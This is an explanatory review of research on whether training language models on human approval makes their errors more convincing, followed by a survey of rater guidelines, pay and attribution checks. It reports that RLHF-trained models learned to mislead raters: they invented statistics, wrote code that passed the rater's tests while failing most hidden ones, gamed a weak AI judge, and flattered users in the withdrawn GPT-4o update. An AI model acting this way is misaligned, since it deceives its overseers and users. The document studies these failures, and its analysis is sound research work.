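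The theorem assumes unlimited ratings and raters whose choices follow their beliefs, with some random noise. It also assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It compares only the best possible behaviours, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a real model.

Knowing what raters can't see can help. Lang and colleagues built four small test cases in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. When they gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater saw and believed, it found the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, no number of ratings could show whether the rater would prefer the agent to be set to hide errors, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater either way.

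### An experiment with reading and programming

Theory and arithmetic show that training on approval can make errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure this with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

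In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

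In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues used three sources of reward. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They did this to imitate the raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

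The table shows the change after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
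| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 points for programming. Accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, raters did worse than chance.

Raters tried as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the reading model's arguments had become more consistent. Before training, its invented quotations were sometimes nonsense, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In one case after training, it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

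After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger increase, rather than further training in general.

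### What the reward model never saw

In a post on ICLR's blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of this effect may have come from flaws in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment, but began looking for problems when their trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

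The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore learn which arguments sounded right, but could not check them.

The language model received only the beginning of each story because the code cut passages to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. The language model therefore had little chance to become more accurate, and could raise its reward mainly by producing more persuasive arguments. In the approval formula, a was nearly fixed, so mainly f could change.

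They then reran the reading task with Arena-style rewards. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose along with reward, going from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%.

The missing text doesn't explain everything, though. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. That fall had been their sign that the model was exploiting the reward, so the change of model or the reasoning step must have made some difference. The prompts for the corrected run also describe an automatic check that flags any quotation not found word for word in the story, which would help a reward model spot invented evidence.

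Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were realistic. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters, who often don't have time to read a long source, as earlier research had done with human judges. They also said that training software often cuts long inputs short and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents.

The reply is reasonable about raters who are short of time, but less reasonable about the shortened stories. A developer who wants accurate answers would avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier research also had other help, such as verified quotations. They also complain that the paper never mentioned the missing story. Its appendix leaves the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the list for the language model, which did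 receive part of the story, so readers couldn't have worked out what was missing.

### What survives of the result

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. It was not the one that produced the 24.1-point figure, although the reward models in both settings lacked the same information. The researchers also didn't ask people to judge the corrected model's answers, so it is unknown whether its remaining errors were more convincing than before.

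Users might still be better off with a model whose errors are harder to catch, if it makes few enough of them. For example, if the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702).

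The programming result has less serious problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though it left the rest complete. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Nobody has rerun this experiment without those limits. The reward for passing two easy tests was crude, but it correlated with raters' judgements almost as strongly (0.59) as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

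The human study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models. It provides good evidence that RLHF can produce convincing errors when neither the model nor whatever scores it can determine the truth, but little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. The 24.1 points therefore aren't a reliable estimate for commercial models. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings, made things up less often than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text.

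Training can also go wrong when the judge has all the text it needs to check an answer. In a more recent experiment on maths problems with known answers, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a Gemini model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which saw the whole question and the whole visible solution. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the judge wasn't good enough at maths and accepted more and more wrong solutions. No people rated the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether human raters would have been fooled too.

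*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a different kind of harm. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received a perfect rating, but on one benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. It also did more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and a rater who checked each claim for factual accuracy would miss this.

### What reward models prefer

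Raters' judgments are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model, so the reward model's preferences are worth testing directly. These tests can also easily change an answer's tone without changing its content, which the experiments on human readers didn't manage to do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models this way, four of them among the best of their kind.

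Researchers compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When X was wrong, all five reward models scored the direct version higher, although an ideal reward model would score the hedged one higher. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right.

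Raters may have taught the reward models this preference, since people tend to rate assertive answers higher for quality. But the experiment doesn't show where the preference came from, and reward models start out as language models that may already have had it.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took questions that a reward model normally got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate came from an old model, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

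The old reward model favoured long answers, as Arena voters do. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite problem. On school maths questions, they were less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was about 480 words long than when it was about 170. So a reward model doesn't necessarily have the same biases as the people whose ratings it learned from.

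Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. To deal with hedging, Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The average difference gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each answer's activity h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction worked for length but not for agreement with users, because any change that made a reward model less likely to accept a wrong suggestion also made it less likely to accept a right one or caused other problems.

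The study tested the reward models but didn't use them to train language models, so it didn't measure how many more false answers would result. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe suggests that even small biases could matter, but how much will depend on the rest of the training.

### Selecting for persuasion

Approval is hard to separate from quality, since people approve of good answers too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion, a goal with no built-in connection to accuracy. They used language models to try to change the minds of 76,977 UK adults about political issues, and measured opinions before and after the conversations. An AI judge with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at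 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

To make the models more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This pushes the replies in the same direction as training on that reward would, but leaves the language model unchanged.

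| Method, tested on open models | Effect on opinion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Using the reward model did reduce accuracy, but only slightly. Training the models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people made them more accurate but hardly more persuasive, so not every method of training for persuasion reduces accuracy.

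Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed more. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the training OpenAI gave the model after pretraining, but OpenAI hasn't published the details, so it isn't clear that approval from raters or users was the cause.

People may not have found the false claims more convincing than true ones. The models were more persuasive when they made more claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones made the models more persuasive. When they told a large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

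A more likely explanation is that models get more facts wrong when they try to supply many of them. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven claims. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one.

If ratings work in a similar way, a model could learn to say more false things because raters like detailed answers and don't check the details, even if they never prefer a false claim to a true one. But the participants were changing their opinions about policy, not judging whether an answer was good, and the models had instructions to persuade them.

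### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Companies also train models on feedback from users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Users may click thumbs-up because they enjoyed the answer, whether or not it was right.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

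The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it's uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

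Approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, block future releases even when users respond well.

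The case is good evidence that a developer can train on approval, see approval in its tests and still end up with a model it considers worse. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because OpenAI didn't report how many false statements the model made, and a model can encourage a bad decision without saying anything false.

It also doesn't show that paid ratings would have had the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment reveals much about training on the judgements of paid raters. A developer can tell raters to look up facts and reject pleasant but wrong answers, but has little control over why a user clicks a button.

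## What written instructions ask raters to do

Some developers and researchers have published the instructions they give to raters. The instructions differ on how much a false date should count against a well-written answer and what a rater should do when a date is hard to check.

### InstructGPT's instructions

OpenAI's 2022 instructions to InstructGPT raters defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed includes examples. Under these instructions, a summary shouldn't add details that aren't in the original text, and if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than reply that "It's not totally clear". The definition therefore covered both faithfulness to a source text and factual accuracy, and an evasive answer could count as untruthful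 without containing a false claim.

For most tasks, the contractors had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But if one answer was much more helpful than the other and only slightly less truthful or harmless, they had to rate it higher, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

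However, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in its final evaluations. When the contractors labelled the training data, it told them to put helpfulness first, and it trained the reward model on those labels. Ouyang and colleagues report this, but they didn't train a second model on labels that put truthfulness first, so it is unclear how much difference the order made.

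The rating form had a checkbox for hallucination and an overall score from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned only from the contractors' rankings. If a contractor ticked the box and still ranked the answer first, the reward model learned to prefer the answer with the made-up claim.

### What has changed since 2022

Several newer projects ask raters about accuracy separately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) includes guidelines for an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons meant for training reward models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) describes comparisons in seven languages, collected to test AI judges. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a set of 1,913 claims that three people labelled.

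| | How raters record accuracy | What they judge | Looking things up | If they can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Box for hallucination, plus overall score and ranking | Whole answer | Not mentioned in the excerpt | Not mentioned in the excerpt |
| Wang and colleagues | Scale for correctness and completeness, plus overall score and ranking | Whole answer | Web search encouraged, AI tools banned | Skip some types of question |
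| Jain and colleagues | One label | Sentence | Web search expected | An option that raters should try to avoid |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | "Which response is more truthful?", plus four other questions | Whole answer | Reliable sources, when needed | "I am not sure", or reject the pair |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | One label, plus one for importance | Claim | Candidate evidence supplied | "Not enough information" |

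A separate correctness scale doesn't always isolate accuracy. Wang and colleagues' scale runs from 1 to 5 and also covers completeness, so an answer with a minor hallucination and an answer that leaves out some details can both get a 3. A separate box for incorrect information distinguishes the two. When raters choose between two answers, they are told to consider the overall helpfulness score first and correctness second.

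Mikhailov and colleagues separate truthfulness more clearly from other qualities. In one example, a user asked for Chris Tucker's first film. One answer correctly gave *House Party 3*, while the other named *Friday* and then contradicted itself by naming *Panther*. The rater found the answers equally relevant, natural and safe, but chose the first for truthfulness and overall quality, citing Wikipedia.

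Across all 2,205 pairs, raters saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4%, but no difference in overall quality in only 13.8%. So in at least 58.6% of pairs, they preferred one answer overall despite judging the two equally truthful. Raters may have judged some pairs equally truthful because they missed an error. Either way, someone who saw only the overall verdicts would learn little about accuracy from most of them.

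### When the rater can't tell

Raters in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* labelled 29.2% of claims "not enough information" and 13.1% false. If they could only choose between true and false, they would have had to guess on the claims that lacked information, or follow a rule such as "if in doubt, mark it true".

Jain and colleagues let raters skip a sentence or answer "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to try to avoid both, and counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. This discourages lazy skipping but also rewards guessing, as most tests of language models do.

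Mikhailov and colleagues told raters to reject a pair if it needed specialist knowledge, if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes, or if they didn't feel confident. Raters rejected 245 of 2,450 pairs. The remaining pairs probably have more reliable labels, but they are also easier to check than the answers people get from chatbots.

Wang and colleagues required their raters to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and questions that needed information from after July 2024. A reward model trained only on their dataset would therefore learn little about accuracy in these kinds of advice, where mistakes can do the most harm.

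According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google used to let contractors rating Gemini's answers skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. In December 2024, new guidance reportedly read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. Google replied that raters also judge things like style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. If the notes get lost when someone combines the ratings, a layperson's approval of a medical answer will look the same as a doctor's.

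Some benchmarks avoid much of this uncertainty by giving raters the correct answer. In *RouterWorld* (2026), raters compare only the final answer with the correct one, ignore formatting and skip ambiguous cases. In *DKL* (2026), three experts judge each answer, and if all three disagree, a fourth decides. An answer counts as fully correct if it includes everything in the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, even if it adds other relevant information. An extra false claim could therefore pass if the reference answer didn't mention the subject.

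### Time for checking

Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first experiment, or one every 2.4 minutes. Mikhailov and colleagues' raters averaged 12 minutes per pair, but this included writing two or three sentences to explain each of their five choices.

Most public information about how much time Google gives its raters comes from the press. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. For some tasks, Google told raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and not to do a "rigorous fact check". Workers sometimes had as little as three minutes. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints the account of a later rater, whose limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes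 to 15. A time limit can be too short for raters to look things up, even when they are instructed to.

### Small errors, serious errors and good writing

Wang and colleagues tell raters to weigh the effect of errors rather than count them. Their example is the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer names the right winner, Spain, but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it contains two errors and the second only one.

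This makes sense for the person who asked, but a ranking can then hide many errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, raters labelled each claim as main, secondary or irrelevant to the question. Only 70 of the 250 false claims were main ones. Recording truth and importance separately, as these raters did, shows how many errors an answer contains and how much they matter.

The instructions are less clear about how to choose between a well-written answer with a small error and a clumsy answer without one. OpenAI's exception for InstructGPT favours the first answer if it is much more helpful. Wang and colleagues tell raters to mark an answer as "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but if the mistake is minor, raters have to rely on overall helpfulness. Mikhailov and colleagues simply ask which answer is most helpful and satisfactory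 for the user.

### A combined procedure

The more careful parts of these instructions fit together into one procedure:

1. Read the question. Skip it if you lack the knowledge to judge the answers or if checking them would take more than 15 minutes.
2. List the claims in each answer, and mark each as main or secondary to what the user asked.
3. Look up every main claim, and as many secondary ones as time allows, without using a chatbot. Save the address and the passage you relied on.
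4. Label each claim true, false or "can't tell".
5. For each false claim, write down what would go wrong if the user believed it.
6. Decide which answer is more accurate, or choose "equal" or "can't tell".
7. Only then judge clarity, completeness and overall quality.
8. Submit the accuracy verdict and the overall verdict separately. If they favour different answers, explain why in a sentence.

The first step follows Mikhailov and colleagues, and the claim labels and saved evidence follow *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. The fifth step extends Wang and colleagues' rule about the effect of errors. Raters judge accuracy before style because people who think about accuracy when they first read a statement seem less swayed by how familiar it feels. It is a reasonable guess that this also applies to reading model answers, but no experiment has tested the whole procedure.

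Suppose a user asks who discovered penicillin and gets these two invented answers:

> Answer A: The Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in September 1928, when he returned from holiday to find that mould had killed the bacteria in one of his culture dishes. His discovery transformed medicine, and in 1943 he shared the Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

> Answer B: Fleming, 1928. Mould got in a dish and killed the bacteria. Got the Nobel in 1945 with Florey and Chain.

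Both answers correctly state the main claim, that Fleming discovered penicillin. The rater looks up the year of the prize, a secondary claim, finds 1945, and labels A's date false. Someone who believed A would have the wrong year but would still know who discovered penicillin. The rater then chooses B as more accurate but may well choose A as better overall, because A is easier to read and explains more.

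Now suppose the rater gives A 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for presentation, and gives B 5 for accuracy and 3 for presentation. If accuracy has weight w, then

overall score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × presentation

A then scores 5 − 2w and B scores 3 + 2w, so B wins only if accuracy counts for more than half of the total. Few raters use explicit weights, but anyone who gives a single overall score has to make this trade-off, so two raters who both found the error could still choose different winners.

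The result also depends on the question. If the user had asked when Fleming won the Nobel Prize, the false date would be a main claim. The rater might then give A only 1 for accuracy, and B would win if accuracy counted for more than a third of the score.

A separate accuracy question helps only if the rater checks the date. A rater who doesn't will probably give both answers 5 for accuracy, so answer A still wins overall. If the rater does check, a developer who keeps both verdicts can see that they conflict, and either leave the pair out of training or use the accuracy verdict. A developer who keeps only the overall verdict would train the model to prefer answer A.

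### Does clearer wording help?

Developers and researchers often revise their instructions, but tests of whether this makes raters more accurate are hard to find. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) describes an attempt to write rules for splitting German administrative texts into single facts. After several rounds of detailed guidelines, agreement between annotators still varied widely, although only three documents had two human annotators.

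Raters with the same instructions can apply them very differently. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the share of ties on truthfulness ranged from 28% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Models may well make more mistakes in Yoruba, which would explain part of that gap. But ties on naturalness also ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French, although the raters judged answers to translations of the same questions. They probably disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count. The dataset has only one set of judgements per pair, so it can't show how much of the variation came from individual raters.

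Clear instructions also didn't stop Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers from rating irrelevant answers as less accurate. Better wording may still reduce confusion about the rules, but it probably can't remove the influence of a reader's first impression.

### Training and selection

The best figures on practice come from Jain and colleagues. In their first experiment, raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly without AI help. In a later one, raters from the same pool, who had done more fact-checking by then, judged 82.7% of the same sentences correctly. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority of three raters with special training in fact-checking, so these figures measure agreement with better-trained people.

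Practice probably explains some of the 7.6-point gain, but nobody randomly assigned raters to get more practice. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some raters had also worked on other teams' factuality tasks.

Formal training has mixed results on tasks other than fact-checking. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two untrained members of the public scored 191 pieces of model-written advice after seeing worked examples and passing a comprehension check. Their agreement with the authors on three scales was between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study had no comparison group without the examples, so the task may just have been easy to explain. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators trained for a semester, with homework and group discussions, to label evaluative language. Their agreement was still too low for the labels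 to be reliable, perhaps partly because none of them were native English speakers.

Many projects test raters before hiring them. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 crowdworkers took a qualification task and 50 went on to the main one. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how well they agreed with researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better. None of its four selection criteria tested fact-checking, which could be measured with claims already known to be true or false. The selected contractors agreed with each other less often than a separate group that hadn't taken the test (72.6% against 77.3%), so there is no sign that selection raised agreement.

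Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. They collected three to five ratings for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. Agreement among the remaining ratings was very high, at 0.89, partly because the team had removed the outliers. Removing outliers gets rid of careless ratings, but it could also discard the rating of the one person in five who had looked up a date.

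### Pay

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people judge more accurately when they earn more for being right. Raters in one group could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right. On sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, they scored 68.9% and raters without the bonus scored 67.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bonus may have helped with harder sentences. On sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The increase was only just statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons the team made. Raters also worked more slowly when they could earn the bonus. The bonus was all or nothing, so a rater who improved from 60% to 75% would have gained nothing. Paying for each correct judgement might work better.

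Raters' ordinary pay varies far more than this experiment could test. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports paying crowdworkers one cent per comparison. At that rate, they would have to judge 1,000 pairs an hour to earn $10. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google's US raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. Mikhailov and colleagues paid $25 an hour, or about $5 per pair. Raters seem very unlikely to check facts for one cent, but the bonus experiment gives little reason to expect that paying more than a decent hourly wage will fix the problem by itself.

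Higher pay also doesn't guarantee that raters make their own judgements. Wang and colleagues' suppliers took measures to stop raters using language models. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report on the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, some of whom had "cheated with AI". A rater who pastes an answer into a chatbot may get back the same plausible mistake, which the developer will record as a human judgement.

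## Checking an answer against a reference document

A rater deciding whether a claim is true may search for a long time, and two careful raters may rely on different websites. Developers can simplify the task by giving raters a document and asking whether it supports the claim. The rater then knows where to look and when to stop. But documents can be wrong or incomplete, so the rater's answer doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

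### How WebGPT collected evidence

Other researchers had suggested this idea before OpenAI built WebGPT around it in 2021. The model used a text-only web browser. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, and it replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. Whenever it quoted a passage, the software saved the text with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model gave a stop command or reached a limit on the number of actions or the length of the quotations. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

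OpenAI's 56 contractors, mostly graduates, compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is and how relevant it is to the question.
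5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They didn't ask raters to do their own research. When choosing the better answer overall, raters had to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, and only then whether it answered the question.

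A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons, and in the rest they had to complete only the last step. The reward model was trained only on the last step, so the labels for support, like InstructGPT's checkbox for hallucinations, didn't directly affect training. The team tried training the reward model to predict some of the other labels as well, but this didn't make it significantly more accurate.

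Nakano and colleagues gave two main reasons for using references. First, claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and raters can judge whether a set of sources supports them much more easily than whether they are true. This should make the feedback more accurate. Second, an unambiguous procedure is easier to write for judging support than for judging truth, so raters should agree more often and the developer should need fewer ratings.

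Both reasons are plausible, but the WebGPT project didn't test them directly. Raters agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with the researchers on 74%, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about as often without references, though their task was different. These figures are for overall preferences, so raters may have agreed more often about whether the references supported an answer. Raters still had trouble with subtle hallucinations. To catch a mistake in paraphrasing, for example, a rater has to compare the answer's wording closely with the quotation's.

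### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave a precise definition of support, which they call "attributable to identified sources". If P is the passage and s is the claim, the test is whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence

"According to P, s"

with a chosen level of confidence. The full definition adds three conditions. The system must supply the passage, the meaning of the claim must be clear in context, and the rater must be able to restate it as a sentence that makes sense by itself.

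Suppose someone asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". The rater has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that says he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968 supports the claim, even though it doesn't state his age.

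The definition also specifies when the rater reads the claim. George Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so a passage that gives this date today supports the claim "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", but wouldn't have supported it in 2010.

Raters apply the test in two stages. They first see the answer without the source and decide whether they understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at this stage was crucial for keeping raters strict, because readers can use the source to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. If the answer is clear, raters then see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the answer. An answer fails if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail.

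The definition deliberately leaves out whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues write that judging factual accuracy would also require a measure of source quality. Their results also show that support can differ greatly from what people usually mean by a good text. Raters found 99.4% of the understandable summaries from a program that copied sentences out of news articles fully supported, but only 54.1% of the summaries that journalists had published with the same kind of article. The journalists probably included things that the article's text didn't mention, since they were surely not wrong nearly half the time.

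### One answer, two sets of labels

Suppose a rater receives this invented document:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital in London in 1928. In 1945 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

The model's answer contains three claims:

| Claim | Does the document support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | Yes | Yes |
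| He shared the Nobel Prize in 1943 | No, the document contradicts it | No |
| He was born in Scotland | No, the document doesn't mention it | Yes |

A rater who can choose only "supported" or "unsupported" would label two of the three claims unsupported, although only one is false. The rater also can't use the document to tell the third claim from an invention such as "He was born in Wales," which would get the same label.

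The label for the third claim depends on whether raters may use outside knowledge. WebGPT's raters could have accepted it if they thought Fleming's birthplace was common knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to assume nothing beyond the text, so those raters should have rejected it.

### Who chooses the document

A document's support for an answer is stronger or weaker evidence of accuracy depending on where the document comes from. When the user supplies the document, as when a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, an answer the document supports is close to what the user wants. A statement that isn't in the contract doesn't belong in the summary, even if it is true.

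When the model supplies the documents, as WebGPT did and chatbots with web search do, the system being tested also chooses the evidence. The user usually wants to know what is true and needs the citations only to check the answer. Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines used this set-up.

A rater who has to find the documents is again judging whether the claim is true. OpenAI used this method to compare WebGPT with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which rarely cite anything. The team removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and told them to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them. It also warned them that answers might contain subtly wrong or made-up information. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, but the team didn't report how many errors the contractors found.

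### How consistently people judge support

The best recent figure on agreement comes from Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*. Three linguistics students labelled claims from 140 conversations after about an hour and a quarter of training. An AI model had split the answers into claims, which the students could correct. They compared each claim with a short reference text and chose one of five labels:

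| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported by the text | 418 |
| Contradicted by the text | 8 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 |
| Out of scope, mainly opinions and personal experiences | 227 |
| Abstention, such as "I don't know" | 22 |

Their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.39 for the fact-checkers in NewsBench, who judged whether claims about the news were true. Agreement among Rashkin and colleagues' raters, who judged whether sources supported four sets of texts, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. People seem to agree more about whether a source supports a claim than about whether the claim is true.

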